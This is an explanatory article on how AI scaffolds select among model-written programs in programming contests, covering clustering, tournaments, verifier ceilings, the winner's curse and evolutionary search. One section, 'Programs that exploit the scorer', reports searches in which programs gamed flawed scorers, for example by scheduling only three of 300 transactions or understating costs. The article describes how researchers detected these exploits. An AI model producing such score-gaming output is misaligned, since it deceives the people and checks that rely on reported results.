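Picking the programs with the longest reasoning from the whole pool did worse than picking at random, but using length to choose a representative from each cluster added 40 points. This may be because the longest reasoning often comes from attempts in which the model failed to find a workable approach. Within a cluster, where all the programs have already behaved alike on 100 inputs, longer reasoning may be more likely to reflect careful work. Samadi and colleagues call the measure unreliable.

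Writing the candidates took about 7.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and choosing among them in the tournament took another 7.3 billion.

### Why voting fails on hard problems

Ordering clusters by size helped AlphaCode but did no better than chance in the GenCluster tests. Samadi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of IOI problems, for which correct programs are rare.

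Suppose 10 of 5,000 candidates are correct and 1,000 share the same tempting mistake, such as always taking the nearest restaurant next in a routing problem. If more than 10 programs share each of 60 other wrong behaviours, the correct cluster ranks 62nd by size. With about eight submissions per subtask, the scaffold never submits a program from it.

Writing more programs doesn't help, because the ranking stays the same. With 50,000 candidates, about 100 would be correct and 10,000 would make the tempting mistake. A larger pool only measures the popularity of each behaviour more precisely. A vote works only if correct programs are among the most popular, and in that case a few random picks would usually include one anyway.

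A majority vote on outputs has the same weakness. Samadi and colleagues counted how many programs gave each output on each test input, and ranked clusters by the total for their outputs. Even agreeing with other programs on only some inputs earned a cluster credit. This method gained 14 points over random choice, compared with 147 for the tournament. Maths problems show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used the data from *Large Language Monkeys* and found that majority voting by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model levelled off at about 43% on MATH, while coverage reached 98%.

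The tournament does better because a program's result doesn't depend on how common it is. A correct program that appears only once in 5,000 still plays 10 matches, and the model can favour it by following the program's logic.

### What more tests do to the clusters

A cluster can contain both correct and faulty programs if the test inputs don't distinguish them. In the problem of finding the largest sum in a list, a careless program might answer 0 whenever all the numbers are negative, although the right answer is then the largest single number. If the generator makes lists of 10 numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, only one list in 1,024 on average is all negative. A set of 100 such inputs has a 9% chance of including one, so the careless program will usually end up in the same cluster as the correct ones. A slow program will too, if the inputs are too short to reveal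 that it is slow. The scaffold may then choose the cluster that contains the correct programs but submit a faulty one from it.

Adding inputs helps to separate these wrong programs from the correct ones. Samadi and colleagues found that the clusters became purer as the number of tests grew, but also smaller and more numerous. A new input can split a cluster but never merge two. On a problem with one right answer per input, correct programs always agree, so new inputs remove only wrong programs from their cluster. Wrong programs can still disagree with each other on new inputs, so a cluster of 200 programs that share a mistake may split into 30 smaller ones, each with its own representative in the tournament. The scaffold may then need several submissions to rule out a mistake that it could have ruled out with one.

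Clustering works less well on problems with several right answers. Two correct programs can print different valid answers, so exact comparison of outputs can split correct programs across clusters, as it does incorrect ones.

### Why the gap to Score@k widens

Generating more candidates raises Score@k whenever it produces a correct program for another subtask. But for the subtasks that a scaffold first solves at 5,000 candidates, perhaps one program in a thousand is correct. The scaffold must then find one of these few correct programs among thousands of wrong ones, still with only 50 submissions.

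A simple model of the tournament shows how extra clusters make the correct program harder to identify. Suppose the judging model picks a correct program over a wrong one 80% of the time and chooses between two wrong programs at random. The correct program wins eight of its 10 matches on average. A wrong program has a 5.5% chance of winning eight or more by luck. With 100 clusters, about five wrong programs do that well. With 1,000 clusters, about 55 do, and a correct program with eight wins ties with or ranks below them.

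Playing more matches would reduce the role of luck, but in the GenCluster tests the score improved little after about 10 matches per cluster. Samadi and colleagues suspect the judging model was the limit. A wrong program that looks convincing to the model will keep winning however many matches it plays.

In 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the 50 top-ranked clusters. But a problem's subtasks share its 50 submissions, so a program ranked 40th for one subtask may never be submitted.

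### The ceiling from wrong programs that pass

If a selector accepts some wrong programs, its success rate has a ceiling, however many candidates it chooses from. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* for systems that keep generating programs until one passes a set of tests. Generating more programs doesn't make the tests stricter, so in the long run the system's accuracy is the share of passing programs that are correct.

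Researchers measured how often programs that passed the tests were still wrong, using two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They selected programs with the original tests and used a much larger set of tests to determine which were correct. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. For several of these models, passing programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so they could not match GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

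Iyengar worked out the exact success rate for any number of candidates. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, τ the probability that the selector passes a correct program, and f the probability that it passes a wrong one. A random candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the scaffold draws N candidates and submits a random one of those that pass, it succeeds with probability

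S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of passing programs that are correct. The second is the chance that at least one program passes. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so their product approaches a/s but can't exceed it.

Suppose one candidate in 100 is correct, and the selector passes every correct program and 2% of the wrong ones. With 10 candidates, the system succeeds 8.8% of the time, close to the 9.6% of a perfect selector. With 100 candidates it reaches 32%, while a perfect selector would reach 63%. With 1,000 it reaches only 34%, while a perfect selector would almost never fail. A trial with few candidates would therefore suggest that the selector is nearly perfect.

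The ceiling is easier to see in odds. A candidate's odds of being correct are p to 1 − p before selection, and τ/f times as high if it passes. In the example, τ/f is 50, so odds of 1 to 99 become 50 to 99. If only one candidate in 10,000 is correct, the same selector produces odds of 50 to 9,999, and about half a percent of the passing programs are correct. When correct programs are a hundred times rarer, a selector must pass wrong ones about a hundredth as often to keep the same ceiling.

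Contests soften this limit by allowing more than one submission. If 34% of the passing programs are correct, eight random picks from a large pool will include a correct one 96% of the time. If only half a percent are correct, eight picks will include a correct one 4% of the time, and using all 50 submissions allowed for a problem raises that to 22%. At the IOI, the argument of Stroebl and colleagues therefore matters much less for subtasks that the model solves fairly often, but it still applies almost fully to the hard subtasks that separate medallists.

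### When extra candidates do harm

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts was often below 10, though this depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. They gave one point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed the tests, and subtracted nothing for computing. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment.

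The harm arises because a program that is the first to pass the tests after many attempts is less likely to be correct than one that passes early. On any single problem, the share of incorrect programs among those that pass is the same at the first attempt and the thousandth. But easy problems produce a passing program within a few attempts, so the problems still unsolved after hundreds of attempts are mostly hard, and on hard problems the first program to pass is more likely to be wrong.

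*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for this in maths problems. If a share p of all answers are correct, a share ρ pass, and a wrong answer passes with probability ε, then the share of passing answers that are wrong is (1 − p)ε/ρ. Suppose ε is 0.1% and every correct answer passes. If 10% of answers to a problem pass, fewer than 1% of those are wrong, but if only one in 500 passes, about half are wrong. Human experts in the same study rechecked accepted answers and found that they were wrong more often when it had taken more attempts to get an answer accepted.

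For software that people will use, a heavy penalty for hidden faults is reasonable. In a contest, a wrong submission does much less harm. It uses up one of a limited number of entries at the IOI or adds some penalty time at the ICPC. With no penalty in Iyengar's formula, extra candidates eventually stop raising the chance of success but cannot lower it. The exercises were also much easier than contest problems. The impostor share rose far more slowly with the number of attempts for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

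Extra candidates can do harm even without any penalty if the selector submits the program that a judging model scores highest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Both top scores rise as the number of candidates grows, but the top score rises faster in the group whose scores vary more. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, the selector usually picks a correct answer from a small batch and a wrong one from a large batch.

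For normally distributed scores, they estimate that the wrong answers catch up at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

candidates, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If correct answers average one point more and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. If the second standard deviation is 1.5, n* falls to 7. The formula treats the two groups as equally large. When correct programs are rare, far more wrong ones compete for the top score, so they should catch up sooner.

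A scaffold in a contest can't measure these distributions directly, because it can't identify the correct programs. Yano and colleagues propose fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores, treating the higher one as the correct group, and stopping when the batch reaches n*. On a hard problem, the higher group may well be wrong programs that score well, in which case the rule would fail.

### What newer selectors achieve

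In reply to the pessimistic argument, Iyengar says that the ceiling depends on the selector and the problems, and can be measured. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs, written by Llama and Gemma models for the CodeContests problems, on both the public examples and the full tests. Wrong programs rarely passed the public examples, and most problems had no correct program in the pool. For these fairly weak models, producing a correct program was a bigger obstacle than recognising one.

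Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make are harder to catch. On HumanEval, 31% of the wrong programs by GPT-4o passed the original tests, compared with 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. This is consistent with what Stroebl and colleagues found, because they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its mistakes pass. Then only 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its mistakes pass, 12% of its passing programs are wrong. On contest problems hard enough that even a strong model is usually wrong, its subtle mistakes become the main difficulty.

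Using several judges might make selection more reliable. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a knockout tournament in which several judging models vote on each match. If one judge is right 80% of the time, a correct answer has a 26% chance of surviving the six rounds of a 64-entry knockout against wrong answers. With three independent judges of the same accuracy deciding by majority vote, the chance rises to 52%. A knockout needs only 63 matches to find a winner among 64 entries, but it doesn't produce the ranking of several dozen places that an IOI scaffold needs.

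Real judges do not err independently. In Iyengar's study of eight judging models on answers to 500 maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct answers by 3%, and the final success rate hardly changed. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. There, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. More verdicts help only when they raise the ratio of accepted correct answers to accepted wrong ones.

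A judge that runs the code can find mistakes that a reader would miss. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called Arbiter to look for an input that breaks a program. It receives the problem statement and one candidate program, and can write and run its own tests. It returns a verdict, a diagnosis and, if it rejects the program, code that generates an input on which the program should fail. At first the researchers rewarded the model only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model nearly stopped running tests, and its accuracy stayed below 60%. They then reserved three quarters of the reward for finding an input that broke a wrong program. This training raised the accuracy of verdicts from 71% to 87% on programs from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad.

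The effect on selection was large. Deng and colleagues tested selectors on OJBench, a set of contest problems, using candidates from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and allowing one submission per problem. Random choice solved 28.9%. The best earlier selector solved 33.5% with 8 candidates and 34.9% with 64, a gain of only 1.4 percentage points. Arbiter, with eight verdicts per program, solved 40.0% with 8 candidates and 46.3% with 64, while perfect selection would have solved 42.2% and 50.0%. The comparison favours Arbiter somewhat, because the earlier results come from other papers and the researchers did not equalise the amount of computing. Even so, the result is good evidence that weak selectors caused much of the gap to perfect selection and that a better selector can close that part of it.

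It is less certain that this would hold with thousands of candidates and very few correct ones. Arbiter's precision and recall on the harder olympiad problems in one training run imply that it passed about 77% of the correct programs and 11% of the wrong ones, so a program's odds of being correct were seven times higher once it passed. That is useful when one program in three is correct, as in that test. If only one in 1,000 were correct and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the programs it passed would be correct. Combining several verdicts should improve on this if they do not repeat the same mistakes.

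Selectors like Arbiter also save submissions, because a scaffold can request as many reviews as time allows. The other source of information is the contest judge, whose verdicts are reliable, but each one uses up a submission. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a system for the 2025 IOI that wrote 40 candidates per round and showed the model the official verdicts from earlier rounds. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) presents GenCorrect, which divides the 50 submissions into five rounds of 10 and uses each round's scores to guide the next.

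## Choosing by measured score in optimisation contests

In an optimisation contest, a scaffold can use the published scoring formula to score every candidate on its own computers and submit only the best few. With AtCoder's input generator, it can download the inputs for a range of random seeds at once. Topcoder runs a similar series called Marathon Matches, and its *Marathon Local Tester Parameters* (2020) describes a tool that tests a program on any range of seeds.

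People automate this work too. In *HEutopia*, the contestant hitonanode shares a template for short AHCs in which one command runs a program on all the local inputs and another tunes its numerical settings. A template like this mostly helps a person improve one program, while a scaffold can run a thousand different programs through the same tests.

### One test cycle

For the delivery problem, a scaffold might generate 100 inputs from seeds 1 to 100. It compiles a candidate, runs it on each input and stops any run that takes longer than two seconds. The scoring program checks that each route obeys the rules and calculates the points. The scaffold averages the 100 scores and keeps the candidate if its average is higher than the best so far. In the ALE-Agent experiments, Imajuku and colleagues used 50 fixed inputs and ran 13 at a time, which took about ten seconds per candidate.

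A plain average is the wrong measure for some AHCs. In AHC016, for example, AtCoder divided a contestant's score on each input by the highest score that anyone achieved on it, then added up the results. A scaffold has no access to its rivals' scores, so it has to divide by its own best result on each input instead. The difference matters when some inputs are worth far more points than others, because in a plain average, a 10% gain on one input worth 1,000,000 points counts as much as a 10% gain on each of 1,000 inputs worth 1,000 points.

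### The winner's curse

The candidate with the highest measured average is usually not as good as it looks. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally good, with a true average score of μ, and the scaffold tests each on its own set of n inputs. If a program's score varies from input to input with a standard deviation of s, its measured average has a standard deviation of s/√n. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed values lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the expected score of the apparent best is

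μ + 3.24 s/√n

If s is 10% of the mean and n is 100 inputs, the best of 1,000 candidates looks 3.2% better than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Using 400 inputs halves this overestimate to 1.6%. The number of candidates has much less effect, since going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the overestimate only from 3.2% to 3.9%.

Real candidates also differ in quality. Let σ be the standard deviation of their true averages. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard result for normally distributed scores and errors, in which the real share of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is

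h² = σ² / (σ² + s²/n)

If the spread in true scores (σ) and the measurement error (s/√n) are both 1%, half of the winner's measured lead is real. The best of 1,000 candidates then appears 4.6% better than average but is only 2.3% better. With perfect measurement, the scaffold would have picked one 3.2% better than average. Noise of this kind reduces the benefit of generating more candidates but doesn't reverse it, since the real lead with 100 candidates would be only 1.8%.

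Hu and Tang measured the effect in a related setting. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and a rewrite replaced the current version if it scored better on a small set of questions. They then tested the final instructions on 600 other questions. The selection score overstated the true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions for selection, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The overstatement should be smaller in an optimisation contest, because the length of a delivery route is a much less noisy measure than a right-or-wrong answer.

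### Running every program on the same inputs

Some of the noise comes from the inputs. In the delivery problem, one random city may have many short orders close to the office, so every program scores well on it. If all the candidates run on the same inputs, an easy set raises all their scores without changing their order. The scaffold can then pick the wrong program only because of noise in the differences between their scores.

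Suppose the 10% standard deviation consists of 8% from the difficulty of the inputs and 6% from how well a particular program suits a particular input (8² + 6² = 10²). With 100 shared inputs, the luckiest of 1,000 equal programs leads the average by 3.24 × 6%/√100, or 1.9%, instead of the 3.2% expected with separate inputs for each program. Matching that 1.9% with separate inputs would take 278 inputs per program. In Hu and Tang's runs, noise specific to each candidate made up between 44% and 60% of the error variance in its measured gain, and noise shared by the candidates made up the rest.

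Testing every program on the same inputs can't remove all the randomness from the scores. A program that uses simulated annealing makes random changes until its time runs out, so it can score differently in two runs on the same input.

### Testing in stages

Testing 1,000 candidates on 100 inputs takes 200,000 seconds at two seconds per run. A scaffold can save most of that time by testing every candidate on a few inputs and running longer tests only on the most promising.

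| Stage | Candidates | New inputs for each | Processor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 18,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 900 | 18,000 |

The total is 56,000 seconds, or 28% of the original time, and each finalist has run on 1,000 inputs instead of 100. All ten finalists probably had some luck in the earlier stages, so scoring them on only the 900 new inputs gives a fairer estimate of their quality. With the same 6% noise as before, luck inflates the final winner's score by only about 0.3%.

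The main danger is that the first stage eliminates the best program. Suppose the candidates' true averages have a standard deviation of 3%, and one program is 9% better than the mean. After ten shared inputs, it has a 99% chance of being in the top 100. If the standard deviation is only 1%, a program that is 3% better than the mean has just a 55% chance. Short first tests are therefore safest early in a contest, when the candidates use very different methods. Later, when the candidates are small variations on one good program, each needs to be tested on more inputs.

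Other systems for improving prompts and programs also test in stages. Hu and Tang cite GEPA, which tries a new prompt on a small batch before a full evaluation, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests new versions on progressively larger sets of tasks.

### Overfitting to the provisional tests

A scaffold that compares hundreds of versions on the same inputs gradually selects programs that happen to suit those inputs. In Hu and Tang's runs, the resulting score inflation built up over the first few rounds of rewriting. After 11 to 20 rounds, it averaged 13.6 percentage points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. A version with a lucky score can also block progress, because a slightly better successor may score lower on the reused questions. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but they could not establish whether it prevented any real improvements.

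The obvious remedies did little. Drawing new questions every round did not improve the final result in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not help over whole runs, and one of them lost most of the available gain on a question-sorting task. Using more questions helped on that task, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 14 points with 16 questions to 24 with 256, but made no clear difference on school maths problems. A final check on fresh questions takes little extra work and at least gives a fair estimate. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

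AtCoder's provisional tests can mislead a contestant in the same way. Suppose a contestant picks the best of 20 equally good programs by their provisional scores on 50 inputs. With the same 6% noise per input, the winner scores about 1.6% above the average of the 20, and that lead disappears in a long contest's final test on fresh inputs. An average over 1,000 local inputs is a much better guide, since the hidden inputs come from the same generator. Under the rules of AtCoder Heuristic Contest 066 (2026), contestants must wait 30 minutes between submissions, so they see far fewer provisional scores than local ones.

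In short contests, the provisional tests decide the final ranking, so a lucky score on them can raise a contestant's rank. AHC006 ranked contestants by their highest score on 100 inputs. Someone who submitted 50 equally good programs could expect the best to score about 1.3% above the programs' true average. Submitting many programs gives a small advantage in short contests, which a final test on fresh inputs would remove. A waiting time between submissions limits this advantage, however many candidates a scaffold has.

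Improvements found on a fixed set of inputs can carry over to new ones. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, took ALE-Agent's best programs for ten AHC problems and had language models revise them for 50 rounds, using scores on public inputs to guide the search. They then scored the best program for each problem once on the private inputs. These programs scored about 2.3% higher on average than the originals. On AHC039, the improvement would have raised the program from fifth place to second.

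### When the judge's machine is slower

A program's score can also change because the judge runs it on a different computer. Simulated annealing tries fewer changes in two seconds on a slower machine, so its answers may be slightly worse. This effect seems to be small. AtCoder's judging hardware was slightly slower before summer 2023, and when Imajuku and colleagues re-ran some old programs on the newer system, the programs' scores and ranks hardly changed.

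Timeouts are a bigger risk, because a single failure gives the whole submission zero points in contests such as AHC006. A program that exceeds the time limit on one input in 1,000 has a 90% chance of passing 100 local tests, and then a 10% chance of failing at least one of the 100 official ones. Ranking by score increases this risk, because programs that keep searching until just before the deadline tend to score higher. A scaffold can guard against this by testing with a stricter limit, such as 1.8 seconds instead of 2.

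Running too many tests at once can also distort the results, because programs that compete for the same processor get less done before the time limit. For ALE-Bench, Imajuku and colleagues rented machines with the same processor model as AtCoder's judge and ran at most 52 programs at a time on 64 cores.

### Programs that exploit the scorer

Testing on more inputs can't correct a mistake in the scoring program. In the delivery problem, the courier must serve exactly 50 orders. If a scaffold wrote its own scorer and left out this rule, a program could keep the courier at the office and earn 100,000 points on every input, five times the score for a route of length 4,000. That program would win every stage of local testing, but AtCoder's judge would reject it.

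*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar case. The study examined 600 runs in which GPT-5 mini repeatedly revised programs for five optimisation tasks. On one task, which was to schedule 300 transactions, the top program appeared to score five times as much as the best of the independent attempts, but it had scheduled only three transactions. Such programs finished first in 3 of the 120 runs checked on this task. At that rate, a batch of 40 runs has a 64% chance of including at least one run won by such a program. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. After the researchers removed the invalid programs, the advantage over independent attempts fell from 406% to 2%.

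On another task, the programs planned cheap ways to send data across a network, and the scorer calculated the cost from network data the programs supplied. Some programs delivered everything but understated the cost. Running them again gave the same false cost, so the researchers had to compare the programs' network data with the real network. A third task was to schedule the requests sent to a language model. Its scorer accepted a program that answered only 2% of the requests, and 22 of the 120 runs ended with an invalid program in first place. The logs showed how many requests each program had answered, so the researchers could exclude these programs without running them again. On the last two tasks, both geometry problems, the scorers checked the whole output, and all 240 winning programs were valid.

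Other program searches have had similar problems. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. It reports that the search produced a program that did nothing, because the evaluator did not check how many entries each program kept. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe a "cheating phenomenon" they saw when they applied Google DeepMind's program-search system AlphaEvolve to 67 maths problems. Some checks tested a condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at selected points, so a function could pass even if it was negative between them.

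*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit rises with the number of attempts and with how often the model writes one. If one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit, a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, the same as for an equally rare correct program. If the exploit earns an impossibly high score, the selector will choose it whenever one appears.

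Scoring errors concentrated in a few programs can do far more damage than ordinary noise. Let ε be the typical error in the score (the square root of the average squared error) over the programs that a model normally writes. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) gives a result from earlier theory that choosing the best of k candidates can lead to a loss of about ε√k, ignoring logarithmic factors. The loss is this large when one program in k has all the error. That program's score can be too high by ε√k, because a squared error of ε²k averaged over k programs is ε². With ε = 1% and 1,000 candidates, the error can reach 32%. Normally distributed errors of the same typical size would inflate the winner's score by only 3.2%.

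More candidates can therefore make the final choice worse when the scorer is flawed. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer school maths problems up to 512 times each, and used a second model to pick the best answer. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. When they also penalised answers that looked unusual to the second model, accuracy with 512 answers was 81.1%. The same penalty could hurt results in an optimisation contest, because a program that uses an effective new method may also look unusual.

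A scaffold can instead check the programs that take the lead. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only when it would have become the new best, which meant about six checks per run instead of 200. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent reads each candidate's code and excludes suspected exploits so that later revisions do not copy them. In an AHC, submitting the leading program early also shows whether the official judge accepts it and gives it a score close to the local average.

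## Fresh attempts and revisions of earlier ones

After scoring a batch of candidates, a scaffold can prompt the model for new programs written from scratch or for improved versions of existing ones. With time for 1,000 model calls, it can use them all for independent candidates or for a single chain of revisions. In a tree search, it picks a promising program, requests several different revisions of it, and then does the same with another. An evolving archive is a looser kind of tree search that keeps a varied collection of programs, including some with mediocre scores, and may show the model several of them at once.

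Whether fresh attempts or revisions work better depends on how many calls to the model are available. Suppose each revision has a 1% chance of raising the score by half a standard deviation (SD) of fresh programs' scores. A hundred revisions then add 0.5 SD on average, while the best of 100 fresh programs is 2.51 SDs above the mean. A thousand revisions add 5 SDs, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000 fresh programs. The two methods are equal at a little over 600 calls. Each additional fresh attempt adds less on average than the one before, while revisions keep adding at a steady rate for as long as the model can still find improvements.

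A chain also tends to keep the approach of its first program. If one first attempt in ten uses the best method, and the model never changes method when it revises, a single chain has a 10% chance of using that method. A search that begins with 30 programs has a 96% chance of including it. The search can still lose the method if programs that use it score badly at first and the scaffold revises only the top-scoring programs. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) says that starting from the best known program can keep a model away from more promising directions, but starting from scratch can leave a good direction half developed.

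### ALE-Agent's tree search

ALE-Agent uses a best-first search, which always continues from the most promising program it has not yet expanded. A standard search of this kind would add one new program at a time, but ALE-Agent adds 30:

```
write 30 first programs from the problem statement and test them
repeat until time runs out:
    parent = best program that has not been a parent before
    30 times, in parallel:
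        ask the model for an idea to improve parent, with one random hint
        ask for code for that idea three times, testing after each try
        keep the best of the three programs as a child of parent
submit the best program found
```

The scaffold ranks programs by the share of the 50 test inputs on which they gave a valid answer, and by their score. When it requests an idea, it gives the model the parent, the best program so far, and the test results for both. The hint is one of four prompts written by people who know these contests. One is about making the program faster, two are about improving simulated annealing, and one is about trying beam search, which builds many partial solutions side by side and keeps only the best few at each step.

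Each program can be a parent only once, so the search can't get stuck on a top-scoring program that the model is unable to improve. If all 30 children are worse than their parent, the scaffold moves on to the next-best program.

Imajuku and colleagues' cost figures work out to about 890 model responses per problem. If each child takes three or four responses, a run has between 7 and 11 rounds. ALE-Agent's search was therefore wide and shallow, and its final program was at most about ten revisions from a first attempt.

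A later version of ALE-Agent, which won the four-hour AHC058, used several frontier models and about $1,300 of computing, according to Sakana AI. That is 13 times what the original version cost per problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues identify the models as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2.

A scaffold can also pass written lessons from earlier attempts to later ones. ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's system for improving existing programs, uses what Lange and colleagues call a "meta-scratchpad". Every few rounds, a model summarises the recent programs and their results, identifies what the successful ones have in common and writes recommendations, which the scaffold adds to later requests. This lets one branch of the search use what was found in another, but it may also push all the branches in the same direction. For this reason, Imajuku and colleagues left a summary of recent attempts out of the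 full ALE-Agent, although their single-chain versions had one.

### The ALE-Bench ablation

Imajuku and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system to find out how much each contributes. They tested three versions of ALE-Agent on ten ALE-Bench problems, using Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of four hours per problem. The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated as the cost per problem divided by the cost per response.

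| Version | Average performance | Cost per problem | Model responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent, one chain of revisions | 1167 | $8 | 67 |
| With expert hints and three tries at each idea | 1264 | $11 | 82 |
| With 30 children per parent as well | 1879 | $100 | 890 |

The base agent's average was in the top 57% of human contestants, and the full agent's was in the top 7%. Expert knowledge added 97 points at most, since the same step also gave the model three tries at each idea. With only ten problems, a gain of this size could easily be luck, but the 615-point gain from the last step is much less likely to be.

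In the last step, the full agent received 11 times as many responses as the version before it and also began branching, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more responses from the effect of branching. A fairer comparison would use 890 responses for independent candidates with the same hints, or for ten parallel chains. A single chain could not have used that many within four hours, because each revision has to wait for the previous one. A plain chain with Gemini 2.5 Pro got through about 70 responses in that time and averaged 1198 on these problems.

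On all 40 of the benchmark's problems, o4-mini-high averaged 841 with a single program and 1520 after four hours of revision, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 832 to 1352. Revision clearly beats one attempt, but the researchers did not report the best of a hundred fresh attempts.

Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2026) compares many more models at five budgets, from one round of self-refinement to 16. For the one-round result, the testers drew 15 programs and took the one with the median score on 50 local inputs. A model's improvement from one round to 16 therefore measures what revision adds to a typical first program. The improvement would be smaller if measured against the best of 16 fresh programs.

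### Evolutionary search

Researchers often describe archive methods in terms borrowed from biology. The archive is a population, a revision is a mutation, and a program that combines two others is a crossover. An early example from contests is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues applied it to past problems from Hash Code in *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (2024). Hash Code was a Google contest in which teams of two to four people had four hours to find good solutions to an optimisation problem.

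People wrote the backbone of each FunSearch solution, usually about 200 lines of Python. The backbone read the input, built an answer one step at a time and calculated the score. At each step, it called a small function to rate the possible next moves. FunSearch rewrote only this function, by prompting Gemini 1.5 Flash with the best versions so far. Most of the final functions resulted from at least 10 to 30 successive improvements.

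The evolved programs reached the top percentile in all eight of Hash Code's online qualifying rounds and beat the best human team in five. The researchers also tested the system with a two-hour limit, which would leave people the other two hours of the round to write the backbone. In that time it tested about 10,500 programs on average, and its score would have qualified for the final in six of the eight rounds. The backbones alone scored from below the 20th percentile to above the 90th, and none reached the top percentile.

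Some human teams still work this way. Takuya Akiba, a member of Team Unagi who works at Sakana AI, recounts that the team won the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest after using ShinkaEvolve to improve code its members had written by hand.

ShinkaEvolve rewrites much larger parts of a program than FunSearch did. It divides its archive into "islands" that develop separately, with occasional exchanges, so that one early success does not take over the whole search. Lange and colleagues describe two ways to choose the next parent. The simpler one ranks the programs by score and picks the program in place r with probability proportional to

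r^(−α)

With 100 programs, α = 0 gives each a 1% chance of being chosen for revision. The best program's chance is 19% at α = 1 and 61% at α = 2. As α grows further, the method approaches hill climbing, which always revises the best program.

The other method gives each program a weight of

σ(λ(F − m)) / (1 + N)

where F is its score, m is the median score and N is the number of children it already has. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and λ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. A program with nine children has a tenth of the weight of an equally good program with none. This is a milder version of ALE-Agent's rule that a program can be a parent only once.

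### Comparisons at equal budgets

Lange and colleagues compared ways of choosing a parent program on the problem of packing 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Revising the original program every time did worst. Hill climbing improved quickly and then stalled, while the weighted method kept improving. The full ShinkaEvolve system beat AlphaEvolve's published result after only 150 programs.

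Later work casts doubt on how far this result generalises. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. One samples programs independently and keeps the best. The other generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully and asks for another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search.

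Each method generated 50 programs for each of the ten problems from the ALE-Bench ablation, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Two of the three authors had ties to Sakana AI, ShinkaEvolve's developer, so they had little reason to make it look bad. Still, they scored the programs on public inputs, and 50 programs per problem is a small number. They suggest that ShinkaEvolve may have done worse because it edited parts of files, while the simple methods rewrote whole programs, or because it followed poor early choices for too long.

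They found a similar pattern on nine maths problems with a budget of $20 per problem. The batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, and independent sampling did so on four. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. On circle packing, however, independent sampling came last, so the problem Lange and colleagues had used to test their parent-selection methods is one that suits revision.

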